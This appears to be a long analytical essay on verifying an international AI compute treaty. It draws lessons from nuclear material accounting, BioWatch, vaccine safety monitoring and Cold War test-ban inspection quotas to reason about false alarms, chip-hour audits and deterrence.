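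The agency generally sets the false-alarm probability to a small value and gives 1% as an example. The purpose is to limit the number of discrepancies that its inspectors have to investigate. For detection it uses three common levels, 20%, 50% and 90%, which determine how many items the inspectors check. If a store holds N similar items and a diverter would have to empty at least D of them to obtain a significant quantity, the inspectors check

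N × (1 − β^(1/D))

items, where β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion. Suppose a store has 200 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium each. A diverter has to empty four of them to get 8 kilograms. The inspectors would then check 11 containers for a 20% chance of detection, 32 for 50% and 88 for 90%. The formula assumes that a measurement always recognises an empty container, so the real detection probability can be lower.

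Each of those measurements can also raise a false alarm. Burr and colleagues mention three standard deviations as a common threshold for the difference between the operator's figure and the inspectors' measurement, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.3%. If the errors are independent, an inspector who measures 88 containers has about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 3% for 11 containers. The higher detection level therefore requires more follow-up work as well as more measuring.

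In recent years the IAEA has made roughly 3,000 verification visits a year to some 1,300 facilities and other locations. If it ran one test per visit with a 1% false alarm rate, it would get about 30 false alarms a year if every state complied. The IAEA actually runs many more tests, but many, such as checking a seal or counting fuel assemblies, involve very little measurement noise.

### Two discrepancies at Tokai

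Two cases at Tokai, a nuclear site in Japan, involved discrepancies far larger than the thresholds above. The amounts are the rounded figures widely reported at the time.

In May 1994 it became public that about 70 kilograms of plutonium, nearly nine significant quantities, had built up inside the equipment of a fuel plant that had opened in 1988. Plutonium powder had stuck to surfaces in the sealed boxes where machines handled it. The material had not left the plant, but the inspectors could only estimate the amount, using detectors outside the equipment. If such an estimate has a standard deviation of 15%, the uncertainty on 70 kilograms is more than 10 kilograms, which is larger than a significant quantity. The operator cleaned out and replaced equipment, and by late 1996 less than 10 kilograms remained in it.

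Safeguards specialists call such material "hold-up". The IAEA warns that estimates of it are less certain than ordinary measurements, and asks plant operators to reduce it before they take inventory. Some of it comes out only when workers dismantle the plant.

In the second case, Tokai's reprocessing plant had separated about 6,900 kilograms of plutonium since 1977. In January 2003, after an investigation of about 15 years, Japan's government disclosed that this was some 206 kilograms less than the plant should have produced, a shortfall of 3%, or about 25 significant quantities. Officials attributed most of the shortfall to radioactive decay and to plutonium that had gone into waste, and later estimated that roughly 60 kilograms remained unexplained. The IAEA did not conclude that Japan had diverted any material in either case.

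The expected amount was itself an estimate, which was part of the trouble. Abbas and Peerani point out that reprocessing plants may record incoming fuel at the value the sender calculated from a computer model of the reactor, because nobody can weigh the plutonium inside a used fuel rod. Decay adds to the error if the records aren't updated. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years, so if it makes up a tenth of a plutonium stock, the stock loses almost 4% of its plutonium to decay in ten years.

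Over 25 years, 206 kilograms averages about 8 kilograms a year. Euratom's inspectors look for such steady drift by adding up balances over several years and checking whether they scatter around zero. If the balances were independent, ten in a row would have the same sign by chance only about once in 500 sets of ten. Inspectors can use this check to detect a consistent discrepancy, but not to determine whether it comes from theft, a scale or a computer model.

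### What carries over to chips

A treaty body could use the balance formula for AI chips without statistics or a 2σ threshold, because chips can be counted. If a data center starts the month with 20,000 chips, receives 500 and scraps 300, it should end with 20,200. A difference of 50 would mean that someone has made a mistake or moved 50 chips. Inspectors would still have to allow time for operators to correct their records.

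In nuclear accounting, a dishonest operator can adjust a suspicious balance by declaring extra waste or an accidental loss. The IAEA calls such entries "MUF tuners", where MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". A data center operator could similarly declare 300 working chips destroyed. To prevent this, the treaty body could require operators to keep scrapped chips until an inspector has seen them.

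Computing totals are more like plutonium powder, because their uncertainty can grow with the total. A site with 20,000 chips has 14.4 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month, which the operator has to account for as declared jobs, idle time and failures. If the unexplained remainder has a σ of 1% of the total, that σ equals 200 chips running all month. At a site with a million chips, it would equal 10,000 chips. Under the 5% false-alarm and 95% detection goals, inspectors could reliably detect a hidden workload of 5,000 chips only at sites with fewer than about 150,000 chips. Similarly, they can reliably detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium only at small plants.

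Chip-hours, unlike nuclear material, can't be stored. With no opening or closing stock, an error in one month doesn't reverse itself in the next, which removes one source of correlation. Systematic errors remain, and they limit how much inspectors gain by adding up months. Suppose the power meter's monthly σ of 2 megawatts consists of a random part of 1.73 megawatts and a systematic part of 1 megawatt. The σ of the yearly average is then 1.12 megawatts, compared with 0.58 if all the error were random. The smallest constant load detectable under the goals of 5% false alarms and 95% detection would nearly double, from 1.9 to 3.7 megawatts.

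With errors of this kind, a hidden load that stays the same every month is the hardest for inspectors to detect, and their best single test for it is the yearly total. That test would come too late for a three-month training run, so the case for sequential tests is at least as strong for AI as for plutonium. A treaty body could keep two running totals for each site, one that responds quickly and one that responds slowly.

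The significant quantity, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium, has no settled equivalent for AI. The physics of a bomb fixes that figure closely enough for a treaty to use it for decades, but the amount of computing needed for a dangerous AI model would change as developers found more efficient methods.

False alarms also increase with the number of sites. A yearly false-alarm rate of 5% per site causes one false alarm every few years at a handful of plutonium plants, but it would cause about 50 a year at 1,000 data centers. A treaty body would therefore have to divide its allowed false-alarm rate across sites as well as months.

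Discrepancies in chip-hours could also be harder to resolve. At Tokai, workers could open the equipment and recover the plutonium. Chip-hours leave only records, and an operator who has deleted the logs can't reconstruct them. Failures and idle time would be a data center's equivalent of hold-up, estimated after the fact and easy to overstate. A treaty that lets unexplained hours reach a threshold before anyone asks about them must also require operators to keep their logs for at least as long as the slowest test takes to raise a flag.

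## From automatic flag to formal accusation

In the reference example, the power meter's 1% false-alarm rate produces about 1,200 false flags over ten years if every site complies. A treaty is unlikely to survive that many false accusations, so the treaty body has to retest flagged sites before anyone makes a formal accusation.

### Three tests in a row

Suppose every flag leads to an inquiry, in which the operator hands over records for a second test. A site that fails the second test goes through a third, and only a site that fails all three is accused. Each test wrongly fails a compliant site 1% of the time, and the errors are independent. The table shows the results of the 120,000 checks at each of the three tests. Its last two columns cover a single real violation in the decade, which each test has a 90% chance of detecting.

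| Test | Compliant cases tested | Compliant cases that fail | Chance that the violation has failed every test so far | Share of failed cases that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly check | 120,000 | 1,200 | 90% | 0.07% |
| Second test, during the inquiry | 1,200 | 12 | 81% | 6% |
| Third test | 12 | 0.12 | 73% | 86% |

A compliant site fails all three tests in a given month with a probability of 1% × 1% × 1%, or one in a million. The expected number of false accusations in ten years is therefore 0.12, and the chance of at least one is about 11%.

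Requiring three positive tests in a row also misses more real violations. With this meter, a test with a 1% false alarm rate has a 90% chance of detecting 7.2 hidden megawatts, and three such tests in a row all detect it 0.9³ = 73% of the time. A single reading with a threshold strict enough for a one-in-a-million false alarm rate would detect it only 13% of the time.

Because so few sites reach the later tests, the treaty body can make those tests much more precise. If the second and third tests each averaged four readings, their errors would halve and they would catch nearly every violation of this size. Overall detection would then be about 90%, the same as for the monthly check alone. A violation that the monthly check misses never reaches the later tests, so the monthly check's threshold should be low. At a false-alarm rate of 5% instead of 1%, the monthly check would catch 97.5% of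 these violations, but the treaty body would have to send 50 inquiries a month instead of ten.

### Fresh data and a different source of error

This calculation depends on the tests failing independently. If the second test only recalculates the first reading, it confirms every false flag, and 1,200 compliant sites go on to the third test. If the second meter shares half of its error variance with the first, perhaps because both sit in the same hot room, about 13% of false flags also fail the second test, and the treaty body has about 155 second-stage cases in ten years instead of 12.

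The new data also have to describe the flagged month. An operator who has just received an inquiry can switch off any hidden chips before next month's power reading. The hashes in Cankaya's design avoid this problem because the operator can't change the flagged month's record without creating a mismatch with its hash, even if the verifier asks for the record years later.

An accusation can also be wrong even when three meters agree and all measure the power correctly. If an operator forgot to declare a 12-megawatt cooling plant, every accurate meter will confirm the excess power. A chip count or a re-run of the declared work would clear the site, because neither depends on how much power the cooling uses.

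If some fault makes a compliant site fail all three tests with probability c in any month, the expected number of false accusations in ten years is roughly

120,000 × (c + 0.000001)

When c is 1 in 100,000, that comes to 1.3, about eleven times the 0.12 in the table. Adding a fourth test that shares the fault would not reduce the 1.3. Two American surveillance systems show how much this term matters.

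### BioWatch

Since 2003 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run BioWatch, a system of air samplers in more than 30 metropolitan areas, to detect germ attacks. Staff collect the filters, usually once a day, and a laboratory tests them for the DNA of a few dangerous microbes. If a screening test finds a match, the laboratory runs several more tests for other stretches of the same microbe's DNA. A second match produces a "BioWatch Actionable Result", and local and federal officials then have to decide how to respond.

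Laboratories declared 149 of these results from 2003 through 2014, according to GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015), a review by the auditors of the US Congress. None was connected to an attack. The program had about 600 samplers in 2015. If that many had run throughout the period, they would have produced 2.6 million filters, or one alarm for every 18,000 filters. That false-alarm rate is more than 170 times lower than 1%, which is excellent by the standards of the power meter.

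Most of the alarms came from a harmless relative of *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularemia. The relative lives in the natural environment, and scientists had no reason to look for it before BioWatch. The laboratories took their screening and verification tests from the same set, developed by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The verification test looked for different stretches of DNA, but the relative's DNA could match those too, so the second test repeated the first one's mistake.

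In 2011 and 2012 the program tightened its criterion for a match and switched to screening tests from the Defense Department. It also added verification tests to tell the dangerous *Francisella* from the harmless kind. Alarms fell from 23 in 2010 to 14 in 2011 and 5 in 2012, with none in 2013 or 2014. GAO did not analyze how much of the fall the changes explain, and it noted that yearly numbers had previously ranged from 4 to 31. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, though. If alarms arrived independently at the rate of the quietest earlier year, two years without one would happen about once in 3,000 tries. The improvement may not last, because new strains keep emerging and some will resemble the targets.

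DHS maintained that BioWatch had never produced a false positive, because the tests had found the DNA they were built to find. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council (2011), in *The BioWatch System*, took the view of the officials who must decide whether to hand out antibiotics, for whom an alarm without an attack is a false positive. A treaty body would face the same dispute over the forgotten cooling plant, since the engineers could correctly say that the meter worked while the accused government correctly said that it had kept the treaty.

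BioWatch cost about $87 million in fiscal year 2015. That budget covered the daily sampling and testing, so it doesn't show what each alarm cost. The loss of trust is clearer. In a DHS planning scenario, an anthrax release exposes a few million people, and antibiotics prevent nearly all the deaths if people get them within three days. After an alarm, officials may need one or two of those days to gather more samples and health data. In *Evaluation of the BioWatch System* (2011), another chapter of the same study, some local officials say they would probably not hand out drugs based on an alarm alone and would wait for sick patients. Waiting would use up most of the time the system is meant to gain. DHS has nevertheless kept BioWatch running, in 32 metropolitan areas according to its *CWMD 2025 Statistics*.

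### Vaccine safety

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which searches American health records for side effects of vaccines, has a better record. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of monitoring five vaccines in a population of 9.2 million, using data that arrived weekly. For each vaccine, the team chose five to seven possible side effects in advance. They compared the number of cases with a comparison group or with past rates, using sequential tests, which allow for repeated looks at the data.

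Ten signals appeared, and nine were spurious. The real one was for a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, which caused somewhat more fever-related seizures in toddlers than separate injections did. That finding led to a change in national vaccination policy.

Chance can't explain nine false signals. The team made between 25 and 35 comparisons, and if each had a 5% chance of a false signal over its whole life, chance would produce one or two. Yih and colleagues list the other causes: imprecise background rates, changes over time in how common a disease was or how doctors coded it, unsuitable comparison groups and miscoded diagnoses. They fixed some of these and regard others as unavoidable in any such system. Data centers have close equivalents, since a software update can change the measurements and a declared baseline can go out of date.

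The investigators checked whether the cases clustered in time after vaccination, adjusted for differences between the groups, and read patients' charts. The charts were the most independent check, because a doctor's notes can show that a database code is wrong. BioWatch's verification test had no comparable source of new information. The team also finished this work before telling anyone outside the project, so the nine spurious signals stayed internal, whereas local officials had to deal with all 149 BioWatch alarms.

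Yih and colleagues do not report the cost of the follow-up in their summary, but another vaccination campaign gives an idea of the committee time involved. During the H1N1 influenza vaccinations that began in 2009, the group that reviewed safety data from several monitoring systems met 20 times, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2012).

### Ten inquiries a month

The 1,200 false flags in the reference example come to ten inquiries a month. If each takes the treaty body's staff 40 hours, including the second test, the work would occupy about three people full time. The 12 second-stage cases come about once every ten months. If each needs ten inspectors for two weeks, they add roughly half a person's working time each year. The burden on each site also seems light, at an average of one unfounded inquiry in about eight years, but a government with 500 sites would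 have to answer five a month.

Staffing for the average of ten inquiries a month would be a mistake, because about one month in twenty would bring 16 or more. A team that can close only ten a month catches up after a busy month only if a later month is quiet. After ten years it would have an average of about 25 unfinished inquiries, or two and a half months of work. A team that can close 15 a month would normally have hardly any backlog. But if the firmware fault described earlier flagged 300 sites at once, that team would need about five years to clear the backlog, because about ten new inquiries would still arrive every month.

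Finding staff may be harder than paying for their hours. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years, so it keeps losing experienced people. The treaty body would need a few people who could tell a bug from a forgery, and AI companies would compete to hire them.

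Posting inspectors permanently at each site, as some treaties have done, is not feasible here. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. The same arrangement at 1,000 data centers would take 30,000 people.

### What treaties put between suspicion and charge

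Arms control treaties have long placed several steps, such as private consultation, between a suspicious observation and a formal charge. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials could raise compliance questions without publicity. The Soviet Union used it to complain that shelters American crews had put over missile silos during construction work blocked the view from satellites. The United States said the shelters kept out the weather, and later made them smaller.

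Privacy can also help a violator gain time. In 1983 the United States found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials said it tracked satellites, and they admitted the violation only in 1989. A commission cannot force an answer, so a treaty on AI would need a deadline after which an unanswered question moves to the next step.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a member ten days to reply to another member's request for clarification. When inspectors send chemical samples out of the country for analysis, at least two approved laboratories test them, and the inspected state may keep part of each sample. A second laboratory guards against mistakes in the first, but not against a contaminated sample.

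Any member may also demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member state, declared or not. The convention's Executive Council can stop one only if three quarters of its members vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope, so a pointless inspection is hard to block. If a state abuses the right, the council can consider making it pay for the inspection. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, which has not entered into force, an on-site inspection needs at least 30 votes from the treaty's own 51-member council, so even a justified one is hard to get approved.

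In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member asked for a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that such inspections go unused when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. They therefore propose that an unusual pattern in computing data should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. The number of compliant sites inspected would depend on when the trigger applies. Triggering inspections at the monthly check would send inspectors to 1,200 compliant sites in ten years, compared with 12 if the trigger came after the second test.

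With a quota on inspections, it matters even more which stage of review triggers them. New START allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. Suppose the AI treaty had the same quota, and one real violator was flagged in a year with 120 false flags. Inspectors choosing flagged sites at random would have a 15% chance of visiting the violator. A second test would leave about one false flag a year, so they could visit every remaining site. The parties will probably want a quota because it protects states from harassment, but it works only if the earlier stages have removed most of the false flags.

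The IAEA's dispute with North Korea shows the full sequence from discrepancy to formal accusation. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. The agency's samples indicated that workers had separated plutonium in other years too. After months of questions and visits, the agency asked in February 1993 for a special inspection of two undeclared sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the agency's board found it in breach and referred the matter to the UN Security Council. The board could act without settling how much plutonium was missing because North Korea had refused an inspection it was obliged to accept.

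### When a mismatch does not show its cause

Chemical samples and plutonium residues usually contain clues to their origin, but a computing record that fails a check may not. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem.

In his design, each side has its own computer in a sealed room inside the data center. Both computers check the operator's records against the hashes and re-run the declared job, and only a verdict on which they agree leaves the room. The audit can end early in any of these ways:

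| What happens | Possible causes | Consequence in Cankaya's design |
|---|---|---|
| The operator can't produce the record, or it doesn't match its hash | Deletion, forgery, a storage error | The operator fails the audit |
| The re-run gives a different result | A false declaration, a technical problem, a different job from the one declared | Investigation |
| The two computers disagree | A fault or tampering in either computer | No verdict leaves the room; investigation |

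The rule in the first row is strict because it puts the risk of storage errors on the operator. Suppose the treaty body audits one record at each of the 1,000 sites every month, and one stored record in 100,000 is unreadable. Compliant operators would then fail an average of 1.2 audits in ten years. Keeping a second copy on independent equipment would cut this to about one failed audit in 100,000 decades, so the rule is reasonable as long as the treaty tells operators to keep two copies.

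For the other two rows, Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on escalating levels of disclosure and investigation that reliably end in a finding of either technical error or malice. He leaves open what the investigation should involve, which he considers partly a political question, and asks specialists in nuclear, chemical and biological verification what their fields could contribute.

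The procedure could start with the steps that reveal least. The two computers could first repeat the job, which would clear up a mismatch caused by a temporary fault without revealing any secrets. If the mismatch persisted, the operator could supply neighboring records to the sealed room, since a broken memory chip would probably have damaged some of those as well. Inspectors could then take the suspect machine away for testing before interviewing staff or reading logs outside the sealed room. This order would give a compliant operator several chances to clear itself before it had to expose anything valuable.

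Cankaya's demand that every case end in one of two findings is probably too ambitious. The Japanese government never fully explained the shortfall at the Tokai reprocessing plant, even though the plant had decades of paper records and plutonium that people could weigh. If a tenth of the inquiries in the reference example stayed open, there would be 120 unresolved cases after ten years. The parties would need a rule for these. For instance, they could keep a running count for each operator and open a joint inspection when one operator has far more than the others.

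Unresolved cases also weaken deterrence. Cankaya uses a condition from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, under which cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. With a 73% chance of detection, the loss must exceed about 1.4 times the gain. If the parties attribute half of all detected violations to malfunction, the effective chance falls to about 36%, and the loss must exceed about 2.7 times the gain.

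### An allowance for faults

Even the best equipment will have some faults, so the parties need to agree how many they will tolerate before anyone becomes suspicious. Cankaya proposes such a limit for faults in the verifier's own equipment. Operators will want a similar allowance for honest malfunctions on their side, though both allowances carry a risk.

An operator's allowance for honest malfunctions can hide violations. Suppose the treaty body audits 1,000 randomly chosen jobs from one large operator each month, honest malfunctions cause three mismatches on average, and nine mismatches trigger an investigation. A compliant operator would reach nine about once in 22 years. An operator that misdeclared 0.2% of its jobs would average five mismatches and reach nine in only 7% of months. That 0.2% is the work of 40 chips at a site with 20,000, which hardly matters, but it is the work of 2,000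 chips for an operator with a million.

A running total narrows this gap. Over a year, the compliant operator would have about 36 mismatches, give or take 6, while the violator would have about 60. The parties could set a monthly allowance for sudden problems and a stricter yearly one for persistent problems. They could also investigate a random sample of the mismatches within these allowances, so that no operator could be sure a given mismatch would go unexamined.

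The verifier's allowance could expose the operator's secrets. The verifier's computer in the sealed room handles confidential data, and the operator can block everything it sends out except the agreed verdict. But the computer could be programmed to fail on purpose, and the verifier could then learn something about the data from whether the audit produces a verdict. Cankaya puts the leak at one bit per deliberate fault. He would set a maximum rate for such faults and investigate if they exceeded it.

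The leak can be larger than one bit per fault if the verifier can see which audits failed. With ten tolerated faults among 1,000 audits, the pattern of failures could in principle convey about 78 bits a month. That is far too little to steal an AI model, which may consist of trillions of bits, but enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key within four months. If the sealed room released only the number of faults, once a month, the leak would shrink to about 3.5 bits a month. The verifier would then not know which audits to repeat, so the operator and the verifier would have to repeat the failed ones together inside the room, on replacement equipment that neither side had been able to prepare in advance.

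## How many false alarms a treaty can bear

Statistical methods can keep false alarms within a limit, but governments have to choose the limit. American, Soviet and British negotiators tried to do so between 1958 and 1963, while working on a ban on all nuclear tests. Their instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so earthquakes in a complying state would regularly look suspicious.

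### Unexplained earthquakes

In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides met in Geneva and designed a network of about 170 monitoring posts. They expected it to identify 90% of the earthquakes that were as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, report that Soviet experts expected 20 such unidentified events a year and American experts 100. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* also gives a figure of perhaps 100 demands for inspection a year. If every country complied, each of those events would be a false alarm, and the inspectors would find only earthquakes.

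The estimates soon rose. In 1959 Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress that the network would confuse 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year with 5-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. According to Richards and Zavales, it was clear by the early 1970s that the true figure for those two countries was about zero. Romney had assumed 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, but modern counts give about 7,500. He had also underestimated the network's ability to detect small events. American estimates of Soviet earthquakes were based on records from 1932 and 1936, and newer data cut the estimated number above magnitude 4.75 from about 100 a year to about 40.

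Seismologists at first tried to tell explosions from earthquakes by the direction the ground moved when the earliest wave arrived, but background noise often makes that direction impossible to read. In the early 1960s they noticed that explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes of the same size. That comparison, together with depth and location, later let them identify nearly every event above magnitude 4.5, but it came too late for the talks.

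The United States first wanted to inspect every unidentified event. In 1960 it proposed a yearly quota instead.

| Date | Estimated unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union, magnitude 4.75 or more | American demand for inspections | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | About 100 | 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 60 (Soviet estimate) to 100 (American) | 12 to 20 | 3, withdrawn in November |
| Late 1962 | 10 to 15 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
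| Early 1963 | 10 to 15 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

### Were the numbers political?

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, an article about AI treaties, that the numbers seven and three were both political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist.

That is true of the Soviet figure. A note to Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) quotes Khrushchev's reply, in which he called inspections unnecessary and said he was offering two or three only to reach an agreement. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the Soviet negotiator Nikolai Fedorenko complains that the Americans still tied the number of inspections to the number of unidentified events.

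The American figure had more science behind it. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, explains that as chief American negotiator he had used a rule of one inspection for every five unidentified events, so 60 to 100 events would mean 12 to 20 inspections. When the earthquake count fell by a factor of at least 2.5, William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, asked whether the quota should fall too. Dividing 12 to 20 by 2.5 gives about 5 to 8, and the United States settled on seven.

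But the one-in-five ratio has no basis in seismology, and the historical record of it is uncertain. Richards and Zavales put it at 30% in 1960, while Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, give 20% on the basis of declassified minutes. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1963), the Romanian delegate objected that the United States had about three times as many earthquakes as the Soviet Union, yet proposed seven inspections for each. If seven was the scientific figure for the Soviet Union, he said, the United States should accept 21, and if it was right for the United States, the Soviet Union should have only two or three.

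Earlier in the same meeting, the American delegate had said that the number of inspections depended on how they were arranged. A state can accept fewer inspections if they are better. The figure of seven was for inspections in which the Americans and British would choose the events themselves, search up to 500 square kilometers around each one and send about 14 of their own experts.

The quotas are easier to compare when each is expressed as the chance of inspecting a secret test. This comparison assumes that inspectors choose events at random and always recognise a test when they visit the site.

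| Quota | Chance of inspecting a single secret test | Chance of inspecting at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 events (American demand, 1960) | 20% | 68% |
| 3 of 15 events (Soviet offer, 1963) | 20% | 74% |
| 7 of 15 events (American demand, 1963) | 47% | 98% |

By this measure, the Soviet offer of 1963 gave the Americans as much as they had asked for in 1960, but two things weaken that conclusion. First, the United States had dropped the magnitude limit in the spring of 1962, so smaller events counted too. Earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 were about four times as common as those above 4.75, and if the unidentified ones increased in proportion, three inspections would have covered only about 5% of them and seven about 11%. Second, Harold Brown, an adviser to the American delegation, thought an inspection had only a very small chance of finding evidence of a test.

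Choosing between the single-test and five-test columns required a judgment about which violations mattered. In March 1963 Kennedy said he wanted assurance that nobody could conduct a series of secret tests. Seven months earlier his delegation had argued that a single test could be valuable. Seismologists' estimates of the number of false flags could not settle that disagreement. Daley is therefore right about the final step, though most of the fall in the American demand from 20 to seven was due to seismic data.

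The two governments did not agree on how many inspections to allow, and the 1963 treaty left out underground tests. Richards and Zavales think the Senate would probably have rejected a complete ban even if the governments had agreed.

### Explosions near the limit

In July 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Each side estimated the other's yields from distant seismic waves. Suppose 95% of the estimates fell between half and twice the true yield. The table shows how often a legal test would appear to break the treaty.

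| True yield | Reads above 150 kilotons | Reads above 200 | Reads above 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilotons | 13% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 125 kilotons | 30% | 9% | 0.7% |
| 150 kilotons | 50% | 21% | 2.5% |

A state that held twenty tests exactly at the 150-kiloton limit should expect ten readings above it, four of them above 200 kilotons. To keep the chance of a false accusation at 1% for a test at the limit, the other side would have to ignore every reading below about 340 kilotons. It would then catch a 300-kiloton test only 36% of the time. A cap on AI training would have the same problem if developers trained right up to it.

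The negotiators foresaw part of this problem and recorded an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation, because weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly. That allowance covered tests that actually exceeded the limit, but it set no rule for errors in the other side's measurements.

A systematic error then made the problem much worse. The United States knew how its own tests in Nevada registered, but seismic waves lose less energy in the rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. Richards and Zavales give the relations that seismologists later worked out between magnitude m and yield Y in kilotons:

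Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

A 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of 6.08. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get about 470 kilotons, so every compliant test at the limit would appear to be about three times the limit.

American officials knew that the sites differed, and in the 1970s they cut their estimates. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argues against Moscow that after officials halved the estimated yields, Soviet tests nearly doubled in size within a year, and the central estimates were again well above 150 kilotons. However, if a 150-kiloton test was originally estimated at 470 kilotons, halving that estimate would still leave about 230. From 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty.

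Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the charge on a failure to account properly for the geology. Separate estimates from surface waves, which the rock distorts less, put the seven largest Soviet tests between 1976 and 1982 close to 150 kilotons. *Lies that stopped a test ban*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, even claimed that the accusers had known from the start that the charge was false, because the right method had been published in the scientific literature before 1974. Some awareness of the problem is well documented, and an American test in New Mexico salt in 1961 had already shown that the relation between magnitude and yield varies by region. But officials could know that a bias existed and still disagree honestly about its size.

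The two governments ended the dispute by measuring explosions at the test sites. In 1988 each side took instruments to the other's site and measured one explosion. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on 1 June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. If on-site instruments narrow the error from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.3, the accusation threshold that keeps false alarms to 1% falls from 340 to about 205 kilotons, and a 300-kiloton test would almost always measure above it.

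So a treaty can survive a false accusation that lasts for years. Both sides kept to the 150-kiloton limit during that time. But ratification took 16 years, and opponents of a wider test ban used the accusation as proof that the Soviet Union could not be trusted.

### When cheating stops paying

The quota talks also led to a branch of game theory. According to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), Melvin Dresher and Harold Kuhn introduced inspection games in 1962 and 1963 with American and Soviet arms control agreements in mind. In the simplest case, an inspector has one inspection and the other side has two opportunities to cheat. If catching a violation is as good for the inspector as missing one is bad, the inspector should inspect at the first opportunity only one time in three, because the other side can then cheat freely at the second. Dean had the same worry about a quota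 of two or three inspections, and told the Soviet side that it would really mean one because the United States could never let itself run out. Von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) covers the general problem of spreading a few inspections over many periods.

In Dresher's model, inspectors never make mistakes. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes later models, by Rothenstein and Zamir among others, in which inspectors can raise false alarms and miss violations. Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus solved a version in which the inspectors also have a goal for how soon to detect a violation.

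In these models, a state can comply or cheat in each period. It gains g if it cheats without being accused, and it loses b if it is accused, whether or not it cheated. The chance of an accusation is A if the state complies and D if it cheats.

A complying state expects to lose A × b. A cheating state expects (1 − D) × g − D × b. Complying is at least as good when

(D − A)/(1 − A) ≥ g/(g + b)

The left side is the proportion by which cheating cuts a state's chance of getting through the period without an accusation. If a state loses four times as much from an accusation as it gains from cheating (g = 1, b = 4), the right side is 20%. If the loss equals the gain (g = 1, b = 1), the right side is 50%.

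A false-accusation chance of 10% raises the D that the first case requires from 20% to 28%. If false accusations are independent of whether the state cheats, they supply the extra 8 points, and evidence of the violation still has to trigger an accusation with a probability of 20%, whatever A is. But false accusations also reduce the advantage of complying, because the difference between the payoffs of complying and cheating is multiplied by 1 − A. At an A of 99%, a state has almost nothing to gain from complying, and at 100%, when the treaty body accuses every state, it has nothing to gain.

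The American ratio of one inspection for every five events gives a 20% chance of inspecting a single secret test. Under the same condition, that chance would deter the test if the loss from an accusation was at least four times the gain from the test. With seven inspections among 15 events, a loss only slightly larger than the gain would be enough.

### Accusations that nobody believes

So far b has been fixed, but it depends on how other governments react. They may cut trade, suspend their own obligations or do nothing. Suppose they scale their reaction to the share of accusations that turn out to be true. The accused then loses 4 if everyone is sure the accusation is true, and 1 if it has a 25% chance of being true.

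The three-stage procedure from the last section, again with one real violation in ten years, shows the effect.

| Treaty body accuses after | Chance of accusing the violator | False accusations in ten years | Share of accusations that are true | Loss b | Chance needed to deter (g = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monthly check | 90% | 1,200 | 0.07% | 0.003 | 99.7% |
| Two tests | 81% | 12 | 6% | 0.25 | 80% |
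| Three tests | 73% | 0.12 | 86% | 3.4 | 23% |
| Three tests, with a shared fault once in 100,000 site-months | 73% | 1.3 | 36% | 1.4 | 41% |

Accusing after three tests deters violations comfortably, whereas accusing after the monthly check catches the most violators but deters none. With three tests, about two false accusations in a decade are enough to lower b from 4 to 1, which raises the chance of detection needed for deterrence from 20% to 50%. These figures assume one real violation in ten years. If violations were ten times as common, accusations would be more believable and the treaty could bear ten times as many false ones.

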